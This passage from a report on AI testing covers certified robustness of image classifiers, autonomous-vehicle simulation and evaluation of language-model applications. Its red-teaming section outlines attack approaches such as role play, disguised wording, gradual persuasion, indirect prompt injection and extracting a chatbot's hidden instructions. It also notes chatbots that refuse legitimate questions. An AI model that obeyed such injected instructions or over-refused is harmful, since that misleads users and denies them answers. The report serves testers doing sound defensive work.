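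Adding more noise increases the radius without more copies, but it also obscures more of the picture. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published this form of the guarantee in 2019 and tested it on ImageNet with ResNet-50, which is normally about 76% accurate. With σ = 0.25, accuracy fell to 67%, and 49% of images were classified correctly with a guarantee within a radius of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, accuracy fell to 57%, and 37% of images were classified correctly with a guarantee within a radius of 1.

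These radii are also smaller than they sound. An ImageNet picture usually goes into the network as 150,528 colour values, and a change of size 1.16 spread evenly over them would move each by less than 1/255. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, each would move by about 5/255. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so it does not hold if a client deploys the classifier without the noise.

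### The price of a provable network

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this also reduces its accuracy. The 2026 competition included six image classifiers trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. For CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the best certified accuracy was 35.5%, from a network that was 57.2% accurate on ordinary images.

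The RobustBench leader's 73.7% accuracy under attack, at the same limit, is an upper bound. It isn't directly comparable with the 35.5%, which is a lower bound for a different and much less accurate network. A client has to decide whether a guarantee is worth so many extra mistakes on ordinary inputs, and in most applications it probably isn't.

Timeouts make certified accuracy less informative as a lower bound on robustness. With a perturbation limit of 2/255, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of images. A wider network scored 60.3%, with timeouts on 14.3%. The first network's true figure could be as high as 72.6% and the second's as high as 74.6%, so these results don't show which is more robust. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images. At 1,000 seconds each, those unresolved runs took almost 35 days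 of computing time.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Proofs usually treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In single precision, a common number format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to attack MIPVerify, a verifier that was supposed to be complete. They took images that the verifier had certified and dimmed each one until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and added tiny random changes to try to flip it. They tested 64 images on five software implementations of the same calculations, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a label change that the verifier had ruled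 out. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

All these images were at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so accidental failures of this kind should be much rarer. The researchers also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier and a forerunner of α,β-CROWN. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, because its looser bounds left a margin for error. That margin does not protect against a dishonest supplier. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN wrongly certified, and Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these attacks.

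The verifier can allow for rounding in the exact software used, or developers can restrict the network to numbers that the computer can handle without error. Both remedies are sounder than checking a slightly larger range than necessary, which Jia and Rinard warn guarantees nothing. A tester can also verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of such code with known answers, which developers can use to test their verification tools. Clients should at least ask whether the proof covers the software and hardware they will use.

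### Whether the proof is about the right thing

A correct proof can still have little practical value. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy counts a test image only if the classifier also labels it correctly, but the proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of the test images, and a new image will almost certainly lie outside all of them. Certified accuracy is therefore an average over a sample, with the same sampling error and dependence on good test data as ordinary accuracy.

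Small distances also describe changes in real images poorly. If a camera moves so that the edge of a white van shifts by one pixel, some colour values may jump from 0 to 255, although the picture looks the same. A proof that covers changes of up to 8/255 in each value does not apply to the shifted image.

Researchers have tried to describe realistic changes directly. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to work out how each pixel changes when a robot's camera moves. The winner proved 93 of the 100 cases and disproved six. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a robot's camera would move in use. Another benchmark uses a generative model to slant handwritten digits. Its proofs cover larger changes, but only those the model can produce.

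The case for proof is much stronger for small controllers. A controller may have only a handful of inputs, such as speed and distance, and engineers can state what it must do over their whole range. The proof then covers every situation within that range, including those that no tester thought of. In the 2026 competition, one benchmark tested whether networks with two to six inputs, which certify the safety of a controller, were valid in every state of the system. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and disproving six. Another benchmark tested whether a small drone's controller would keep it stable, and two tools settled all 80 cases, finding that it would in 68.

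Properties taken from industrial uses can also be more meaningful than pixel distances. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied networks that estimate how long a part will last. One of the properties is that the estimate stays within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 cases, and the property being tested failed in 17 of those cases.

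These proofs still depend on a model of the physical world. In the drone example, that model is a second network trained to imitate the drone's movements. If the real drone moves differently from the model in a gust of wind, the controller may fail even though the proof is correct.

### Checking at run time

If nobody can prove in advance that a network is safe, engineers can check its behaviour while it runs. A run-time monitor is a separate, usually much simpler program that compares the system's behaviour with a written rule. If the system is about to break the rule, the monitor can raise an alarm or switch to a safe fallback. The engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the fallback, however large the network is.

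Farrell and colleagues describe a monitor for a simulated warehouse that checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker. It can do this without information about why the robot moved. They also describe a robotic arm for collecting space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, such as avoiding collisions and gripping the object in the right place. Run-time monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. The trials also showed that the physical hardware could not meet some requirements that the system seemed to meet in simulation.

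Proof and monitoring can be combined. An underwater vehicle described in the same report follows pipes and cables using a network that interprets sonar images. Its developers applied verification to the network and parts of the complete control system, and added monitors to run during missions. They also recalculate which positions the vehicle could reach as conditions change, because they cannot know the currents in advance.

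A monitor must be able to observe whatever its rule refers to. A separate sensor can easily check the distance to a worker, but a monitor that relies on a car's own pedestrian detector will miss any pedestrian the detector misses. The monitor also needs a safe action to take and enough time to take it. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

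## Simulation and scenario testing

Engineers use simulators to test driving software in situations that are too dangerous to stage on real roads, such as hard braking on a motorway, where the traffic behind determines whether there is a crash. A simulator is a program that models the road, the traffic, the sensors and the car's movement. The real driving software runs inside this model. Its commands move the simulated car, and the car's new position determines the software's next inputs.

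Road testing alone would take too long. The average American driver has about 1.9 crashes per million miles, according to Feng, Sun and colleagues in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. An automated car would have to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often, by the rule of three. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so comparing fatality rates would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, according to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. Testing may also have to start again after a software update.

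For other machines, the problem can be where they operate. The mine-inspection drone mentioned earlier has no GPS underground, so it must retrace its path and land if it loses its signal. Farrell and colleagues report that its developers used laboratory experiments and a simulated mine with obstacles such as people, where a mistake could not injure anyone or start a fire.

### From a list of situations to a scored run

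Engineers describe a scenario at four levels, which *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces to a research project called PEGASUS. A functional scenario is a plain description, such as "a car cuts in ahead". An abstract scenario states this formally enough for a program to process. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every value and is ready to run.

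Test scenarios come from operating conditions, crash records and experts' lists. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, start with a library of driving skills and keep those the car will need where it will drive. They applied the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. In *Part II* (2026), they chose 14 skills for town driving. The types of collision that match these skills made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021, so the test did not cover the types that made up more than a third of crashes.

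The next step is to vary the parameters, which for a cut-in are the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. The team extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset and graded each combination by how hard the automated car would have to brake. They left out trivial cases and cases that required harder braking than any human driver in the data had managed. They sampled the rest most densely where the braking was hardest, which gave 36 cases. They ran each case three times and counted a collision in any run as a failure.

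Autoware passed six of the 14 tests. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 79% of the cases where someone crossed elsewhere. It also overreacted to a vehicle cutting in in 81% of cases, which Liu and colleagues consider undesirable because unexpected braking can cause a rear-end crash. The simulator gave Autoware the true position of every road user, so all these errors came from its decisions. For the same reason, the tests provided no evidence about its ability to detect pedestrians.

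The method assigns 95% confidence to a pass, on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. Without that assumption, 36 passes in randomly drawn cases would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 8%.

Crash records can also supply complete scenarios. In their review of research on simulated driving tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues counted six studies that rebuilt real crashes in a simulator from evidence. These scenarios may make the driving software look better than it is, because crashes that people caused don't show mistakes that only a machine would make.

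### Estimating a failure that almost never happens

A set of scenarios does not give a crash rate unless the tester also knows how often each one occurs. The direct approach is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. If the car crashes in a fraction p of runs, the relative standard error after n runs is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

To estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with an error of 10%, a tester needs 100 million runs, which would produce 100 failures on average. With 100,000 runs, the tester has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Plain sampling therefore usually returns an estimate of zero, which gives no idea of how small the probability is. *Safe Start* (2026) describes this as the method's basic weakness.

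Importance sampling makes the dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for having done so. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one run in 10,000, and the car crashes in one in 100 of those runs but never otherwise. Its crash rate is one in a million. The tester now changes the simulated traffic so that the cut-in happens in half of all runs. In 20,000 runs there will be about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Since the cut-in is 5,000 times as common as in ordinary traffic, each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash:

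100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000 = 1 in a million.

The relative error is again about 10%, but the tester needed 20,000 runs instead of 100 million. In general, the estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the probability of that run in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the altered traffic.

Wrong scenario weights produce a crash-rate estimate that looks precise but is wrong. If the weights assume that dangerous cut-ins happen in one run in 10,000, but they actually happen in one in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and extra runs will not reveal the mistake.

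The altered traffic can also hide a failure. Suppose the car would also crash in one ordinary run in a million because a lorry sheds its load, bringing the true crash rate to two in a million. If the altered traffic makes these crashes 100 times rarer, the tester has about a 0.02% chance of seeing one in 20,000 runs, and will almost certainly report half the true rate. If one does occur, it counts as 100 crashes and raises the estimate to about 5,000 in a million. The estimates would average out to the true rate over endless repetitions of the test, even though nearly all of them would be wrong.

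Feng and colleagues published the best-known demonstration for cars in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. For training, they discarded the moments when no crash was possible, which were more than 99% of the total. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic and 91,000 in traffic altered by the network, about 2,100 times fewer. They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two empty test tracks, and reached the same precision in 156 runs on one and 117 on the other, instead of an estimated 20 million or more.

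The weights were essential because the car crashed in about three runs in 1,000 in the altered traffic, some 20,000 times its rate in ordinary simulated traffic. A variant of the network trained on data from its own changing behaviour underestimated the crash rate even with weighting. The speed-up compares two versions of the same simulated world, so it measures efficiency and cannot confirm that the crash rate would hold on a real road.

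The Michigan group has since used the approach to test Autoware over about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity. Liu and colleagues estimated three crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. At that rate, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so importance sampling was hardly necessary. The laps were more useful for finding faults. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck, a bug that its developers then fixed. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because it ignored traffic lights when making predictions.

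### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without trying to measure their frequency. Researchers first developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance software. A learning program disturbs the system at each step and receives a reward for causing a collision with the most probable disturbances it can find.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario a car cuts in on a highway, and the program adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The score for a run is

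Σ log p(aₜ) − (α + c × d_min, if there was no collision),

where p(aₜ) is the probability density of the error at step t, d_min is the smallest distance between the vehicles, and α and c set the size of the penalty. In the main experiment these were 5,000 and 1,000, so a run that ended with a miss of two metres lost 7,000 points. The penalty for a near miss teaches the program to get closer on the next attempt.

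| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The random runs suggest that, with errors of the assumed size, the truck's crash rate is below about 0.15%, though none of these percentages is the rate itself. The 94.6% is how often the search succeeded after training, which it did by using extremely improbable errors. Its collisions had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for those from the diffusion method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far. That difference makes the search's collisions less probable by a factor with hundreds of digits. Stress testing also tended to find the same failure repeatedly, while the diffusion method found more varied failures but needed over 20 times as much computation per collision.

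A failure found in testing is still valuable if engineers can learn from it. The team examined nine collisions from the diffusion method, judged that the truck could not have braked hard enough in four of them, and attributed the other five to the planner. Three of the nine authors work for Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, and the paper presents the absence of collisions in random runs as a sign of high reliability. A simple driving model crashed in 40% of its random runs, which lends this some support, but the published results cover very few manoeuvres.

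Some tests report the share of parameter combinations that are dangerous. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) shows that this share is equivalent to a crash rate only when each combination is weighted by its real-world probability. A car that fails in 4% of combinations may crash less often than one that fails in 2%, if the situations in which it fails rarely arise.

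### Comparing simulation with the track

A simulator can miss failures that would happen on the road, which gives false confidence, or produce failures that would not happen there, which wastes engineers' time.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in simulation and on a full-size car. The car turned right while a pedestrian crossed, paused and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before pausing and how long they paused. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe.

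They then repeated seven of the cases on a track with a dummy, in 23 runs. The two cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe in five of eight runs, including one collision. The five that had passed were safe in 14 of 15. So the simulator was useful for choosing what to test, but less good at predicting safety margins. In one case it predicted a closest approach of 5.85 metres, but the car came within 1.94 metres in one of the track runs.

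More recent experiments with a model car produced larger disagreements. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same courses in simulation, in reality and in mixed reality, where virtual objects are added to a real car's sensor data as it drives. They tested two driving systems, one with separate modules that used laser depth measurements and one with a single network that turned camera images into steering.

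| Test | Failures in reality | In simulation | In mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The samples are small, but the differences are large and go in both directions. Perception explains the difference in the first row. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed every run in both settings. The test that produced Autoware's simulated crash rate also supplied true positions, so that rate may be too low.

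*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) interviewed engineers at several companies, who made a similar distinction. They thought a simulator could be adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception, since reflections, shadows and materials are difficult to reproduce. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers must compare simulated rain with real-world data, and that being able to control and repeat the rain is not enough.

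Other road users are just as hard to imitate. In the Mcity simulation, each simulated driver occasionally overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles. Liu and colleagues adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crash types resembled real records. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's data. The match is encouraging but weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had tuned the simulator to crash statistics. They had no real data to check the simulated speeds, traffic density or waiting times at lights. A correct crash rate among human drivers also does not show how people would behave around an automated car.

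Research on these problems seldom measures safety outcomes or tests complete driving systems, which is the evidence buyers most need. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and 37 tested a complete driving system. Making a simulated street look more realistic does not necessarily make the pass or fail result more accurate.

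Some researchers limit their claims accordingly. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of tests in the widely used CARLA simulator, does not argue that its results transfer directly to the road. Yu and colleagues' safety case for SimLingo names CARLA as its context, so it supports a claim about driving in that simulator.

### When the simulator is itself learned

Developers increasingly build simulators from learned components. The 2026 review counted 41 studies that used generative methods to create or alter sensor data and scenes. Some of these methods reconstruct a recorded street so that a virtual camera can move through it. The engineers in *In the Driver's Seat* saw one such technique, Gaussian splatting, as a way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Other models learn from driving logs how vehicles react to each other.

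Those logs contain few crashes, so a model trained on them has few examples of the events that matter most. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, which retrieves records of real crashes that suit the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated traffic. World models, networks that predict how a whole scene will develop, may eventually replace more of the simulator. Liu and colleagues consider them promising but think realistic human driving over long periods is still an unsolved problem.

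A learned simulator needs to be checked as carefully as the car, which means testing it on held-out data, scoring it separately on unusual conditions, and checking it again after retraining. If the simulator and the driving software learned from the same recordings, both may be missing the same situations. For example, if the recordings include no people in wheelchairs, the simulator will not generate any, and the car can pass without being tested on them.

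Errors in a learned traffic model also distort importance-sampling estimates. The weight for a run is the product of the ratios of natural to altered probability at every step where the tester changed the traffic. If the model understates the natural probability of a dangerous manoeuvre by 20% at each of ten steps, the weight is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its proper value, and the estimated rate of such crashes is about nine times too low. A search program rewarded for collisions will exploit any simulator flaw that produces them, such as a pedestrian who vanishes behind a van and reappears in front of the car.

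Developers can guard against this by keeping some crash records out of the simulator's training and checking whether it reproduces them. They can also repeat a sample of simulated runs on a track. The sample should include runs that the car passed, since repeating only the failures would never reveal where the simulator wrongly passed the car. The sample will be small because track tests take so much time and labor. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up one scenario, and another half day to complete about 25 runs.

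## Testing applications and agents built on language models

Testers can question a finished chatbot directly, without a simulator or a test track, because each question costs almost nothing and usually endangers nobody. The hard part is deciding whether the answer is acceptable. Agents are harder to test because they also take actions, and a mistake during a test could delete a file or send an email to a stranger.

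### How 17 projects went about it

Singapore's 2025 trial, the source of the hospital example, produced useful case reports on commercial testing. The AI Verify Foundation required each application to be live or intended for release, and required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it. Of the 17 applications, 12 served staff and five served customers or the public. Fifteen summarised text, 13 used retrieval-augmented generation, and only three used a language model to direct an agent. Twelve kept a person in the loop.

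Every project had to make four choices.

| Choice | Question | Example from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Which failures matter most? | Unfair bias, for a tool that screens job candidates |
| Metric | How will the tester turn that risk into a number? | The share of refused questions that Changi Airport's chatbot should have answered |
| Data | What inputs will the application receive? | Questions that a language model wrote from a road-safety document |
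| Evaluator | Who or what will score the outputs? | Python scripts, for the hospital's report summaries |

Inaccurate or incomplete output was the most common concern and a priority in at least 15 projects. For test data, ten projects simulated unusual situations, nine used examples specific to the application and seven used red-teaming. Five apparently used standard benchmarks, though the foundation mislabelled that bar in its chart.

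The foundation also gives conflicting counts of how many projects used each type of evaluator. Its table lists human reviewers in 14 projects, model judges in 13 and rule-based checks in nine, but its text gives 13, 14 and ten, respectively. By either count, most projects used both human reviewers and model judges.

Two testing tools can use the same name for different metrics. One tool's "faithfulness" score may measure whether the source supports an answer, while another's may measure only whether the source contradicts it. If a clinic's chatbot uses the clinic's website as its source and says that parking is free, but the website does not mention parking, the answer fails the first test and passes the second.

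Two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands of test cases, compared with the usual few hundred. Thirteen projects struggled to find suitable data, five had slow or limited access to the application, five had trouble with confidentiality, four could not see enough of the application's internal steps, and three had difficulty reproducing results.

The trial is good evidence of what testers do and find difficult. But the organisers did not ask to see the test results, so it cannot show which methods found the most faults or whether any application became safer. Its recommendations also come largely from firms that sell testing.

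IMDA used the trial's lessons in its starter kit of January 2026, a set of voluntary guidelines. The kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. To test for bias, a tester can compare decisions across groups, or change one attribute of a candidate, such as sex, and see whether the decision changes. For undesirable content and data leaks, the kit also includes a measure of helpfulness, because a chatbot could avoid both by refusing every question.

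IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with a larger number of unusual cases where the risk is higher. These numbers are enough to find common faults, but by the formula for failure-free cases, 50 answers without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

The trial continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. To join, an application had to offer the organisers new knowledge, such as about a risk or an industry that the trial had not covered (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, AI Verify Foundation reported. One was a Thai bank group's internal chatbot. The testing firm Vulcan tested it in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters, because a test in formal Thai alone would have missed much of how people type.

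### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Changi General Hospital wanted to use its summariser at scale without a person checking every report, so it needed an automatic score that agreed with its experts. It had already tried a standard measure of summary quality. AI Verify Foundation describes how SoftServe added more detailed checks and compared them with that existing score. The scripts mentioned earlier compared eight key facts and the final recommendation with the experts' answers. The hospital changed the tool's prompt so that it listed the facts in a fixed format, which a script could read. Two further checks did not need the experts' answers:

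- A script applied the medical guideline to the tool's own facts, to see whether its recommendation followed from them.
- Another script looked for contradictions, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a kind of polyp) in a report where the tool had counted none.

Together, the results help locate a fault. If the facts are right and the recommendation is wrong, the tool has misapplied the guideline. If a fact is wrong but the recommendation follows from it, the tool has misread the report.

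The checks also suggested a fix, which was to extract the facts one at a time. This appeared significantly more accurate than asking for all eight in one prompt. A single score for the whole summary would not have revealed this fix.

One weakness was that the hospital altered the prompt to make the test possible, so the tested version differed slightly from the original. The team had also planned to check the experts' answers for contradictions but did not do so during the trial, and a mistake in those answers would count against the tool. The testers thought that 100 reports could not represent the variety of real ones. Scripts work here because eight facts capture most of what the doctor needs, but nobody could write a similar script to decide whether an email to a wealthy client is tactful.

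The same approach works for other parts of an application. IMDA recommends testing a component by itself, or switching it off and measuring the difference. Suppose a chatbot gives 2 harmful answers to 200 prompts with its output filter on, and 20 with it off. The client knows that the filter blocks most of the harmful answers, and that the chatbot will become much less safe if somebody changes the filter or an attacker gets round it.

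### Model judges

Testers usually have open-ended text scored either by human experts, who are slow and expensive, or by a language model acting as a judge. The tester gives the judge the question, the application's answer, the criteria for an acceptable answer and sometimes a reference answer, then asks for a verdict. Shahul E.S. of the testing company Ragas, writing in the AI Verify Foundation report, advises choosing one to three qualities to score and using pass or fail where the boundary is clear. The human reviewers should also write down their reasons, which the tester can use to improve the judge's instructions.

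Judges make systematic mistakes. IMDA warns that they may give different verdicts on different runs and may favour longer answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that their verdicts can depend on the wording of the instructions, the order in which they receive two answers, and gaps in their knowledge. Testers can check for some of these problems by repeating a sample of verdicts and swapping the order of the answers. Leigh Bates of PwC says there is also a risk that a judge will be biased if it belongs to the same family of models as the application, though PwC had not observed this in its own tests.

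Testers therefore need to calibrate every judge against people. Experts score a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the tester compares the two. When failures are rare, the overall rate of agreement is a poor summary, because a judge that passed every answer would still agree with the experts on most answers. Accuracy has the same problem in the disease-screening example. The tester instead needs to measure the judge's sensitivity (the share of bad answers it flags) and its specificity (the share of good answers it passes).

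With those rates the tester can correct the judge's score. The judge flags some bad answers and, by mistake, some good ones, so

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 8% of answers, catches 80% of true failures and clears 95% of good answers. The corrected failure rate is

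(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%,

half the raw figure. Out of 1,000 answers, 40 are bad and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 good ones, which makes 80 in total.

Errors of this kind can also hide real differences. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to the share of correct answers, and uses the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. That judge would give a model with 50% true accuracy a score of 60% and a model with 90% true accuracy a score of 84%, shrinking the real gap from 40 points to 24.

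The accuracy of the corrected failure rate depends on how precisely the calibration measured the judge. Suppose the 95% specificity in the first example comes from 200 good answers, of which the judge passed 190. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity is then about 91% to 97%, and the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to about 7%, even if the tester knows the other figures exactly.

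If the experts had read 200 answers chosen at random and found eight failures, the interval would have been about 2% to 8%. When failures are this rare, a judge adds little to an estimate of how often they happen, but it is more useful for finding them. By reading only the 80 flagged answers out of 1,000, the experts would see 32 of the 40 failures.

Comparing two products is even riskier. Suppose both fail 4% of the time and the judge catches 80% of each product's failures, but it passes 95% of the first product's good answers and only 93% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more briefly. The judge will flag 8.0% of the first product's answers and 9.9% of the second's. If the tester calibrated the judge only on the first product and applies that correction to both, the second will appear to fail 6.6% of the time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends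 that testers justify any shared calibration, and warns that even a modest remaining bias can reverse a close comparison. Its checklist also includes reporting the judge's error rates, the size of the calibration sample and what the confidence intervals cover.

### Testing the product that people use

An application combines a language model with instructions, search, filters and sometimes data from other organisations. Any of these can change an answer, so testing the model alone may give the wrong impression of the application.

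Testing a language model separately from the application built on it could find errors that the application's users would not encounter. For example, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, the company planned to show Americans information from Democracy Works, an organisation that supplies voting details, when they asked ChatGPT where to vote or how to register. A tester who put the same question to the underlying model through the developer interface might never see that information.

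The product can also change between tests. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT and Google AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions, although their accuracy was improving. CyberScoop reports that in February 2026, between the study's two rounds, Google AI stopped writing summaries for election questions in private browsing windows and gave only links. The kind of answer a tester received that month could therefore depend on the date and the browser window. A usable report has to record both, along with the product, interface, account settings and tester's location.

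A chatbot's failure rate depends on how failure is defined. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29% of chatbots' answers to general English questions about the election were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. About 16% were only incomplete or unclear, while 12% could have seriously misled a voter. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave election day as November 4, a day late. A company could fairly quote either 12% or 29% as its failure rate, so the client should define failure before the test.

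If a hospital adds its own instructions and documents to a model, the supplier's test scores do not cover the resulting application. Testing the model separately still helps a client choose which model to buy or trace the cause of an error.

### Red-teaming

A standard test uses the same questions regardless of how the application answers. In red-teaming, the tester adapts each question to the previous answer, which makes red-teaming better at finding faults that nobody anticipated or that appear only in a long conversation. IMDA distinguishes content red-teaming, which looks for harmful or confidential output, from cybersecurity red-teaming, which examines the whole technical system. IMDA also includes harmless but confusing questions in red-teaming, since ordinary users ask those too.

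People are good at finding problems that depend on local knowledge or on what could harm a particular client. In the Singapore trial, Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential intellectual property and its hidden instructions. AIDX, another testing firm, wrote starting prompts about religious, racial and cultural sensitivities in Malaysia for a chatbot that serves the public there.

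Automated red-teaming uses a second language model to write the attempts, read the answers and try again. PRISM Eval made thousands of attempts on Changi Airport's chatbot, covering six areas of content safety. Common approaches include role play, disguised wording and gradual persuasion. Testers also place hostile instructions in any documents or web pages the application reads, which is called indirect prompt injection.

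The budget for attempts has a large effect on the result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attack attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. One testing firm could therefore report a 2% success rate and another 87% for the same application, because the first counted attempts and the second counted goals reached within 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since slight rewordings of one failed prompt add little, while a skilled attacker learns from each failure and may do better than this calculation suggests.

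If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, 100 unsuccessful attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Someone therefore has to read the successes it flags before they go into a report.

Testers also choose different goals, give the attacker different amounts of information and disagree about whether a partial answer counts as a success. Success rates from different firms are therefore rarely comparable. Comparing one application before and after a repair is more reliable, provided the tester uses the same goals, budget and judge both times, and adds new attacks in case the repair blocks only the old ones. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI suggests measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards, which at least gives the client some idea of the effort an attacker needs.

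As with image classifiers, a defence that stops a published list of attacks may fail against an attacker who knows how the defence works. When Advai tested Checkmate, a fact-checking service, it refined its attacks using its knowledge of how one step passed work to the next. A client that hides this information from its testers will probably get a better test result but learn less from it. The client also has to count the legitimate questions that a defence blocks. At the airport, Guardrails AI checked whether the chatbot refused questions that it was supposed to answer and had the documents to answer.

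### The tools

Testers can run much of this work with free, open-source software.

| Tool | Publisher | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation | Runs benchmarks and red-teaming on models and applications, including tests from IMDA's starter kit |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Lets testers write their own evaluations, combining a dataset, the steps a model or agent takes and a scoring method |
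| garak | NVIDIA | Scans a model or chatbot with many known kinds of attack and reports which ones appear to work |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Automates red-teaming, including attacks that develop over several turns of conversation |

Moonshot requires the least programming. The user selects an application, enters its access key and picks a risk to test, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. Inspect suits teams that want to design their own tests, particularly of agents, because it can run an agent's tools in an isolated environment and record each step.

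These tools come with evaluators, and changing the evaluator can change the score. For one set of harmful prompts, Moonshot uses LlamaGuard-2-8B, a model trained to recognise unacceptable content. IMDA says this evaluator misses fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives it considered. A user who wants to count refusals instead can substitute another evaluator. A report therefore needs to give the versions of the tests and the evaluator as well as the name of the tool.

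None of the tools can determine which risks matter to a client. A scan with thousands of general attacks may never include a test of the hospital's summariser on a report with an unusual abbreviation.

### Agents: tools, actions and permissions

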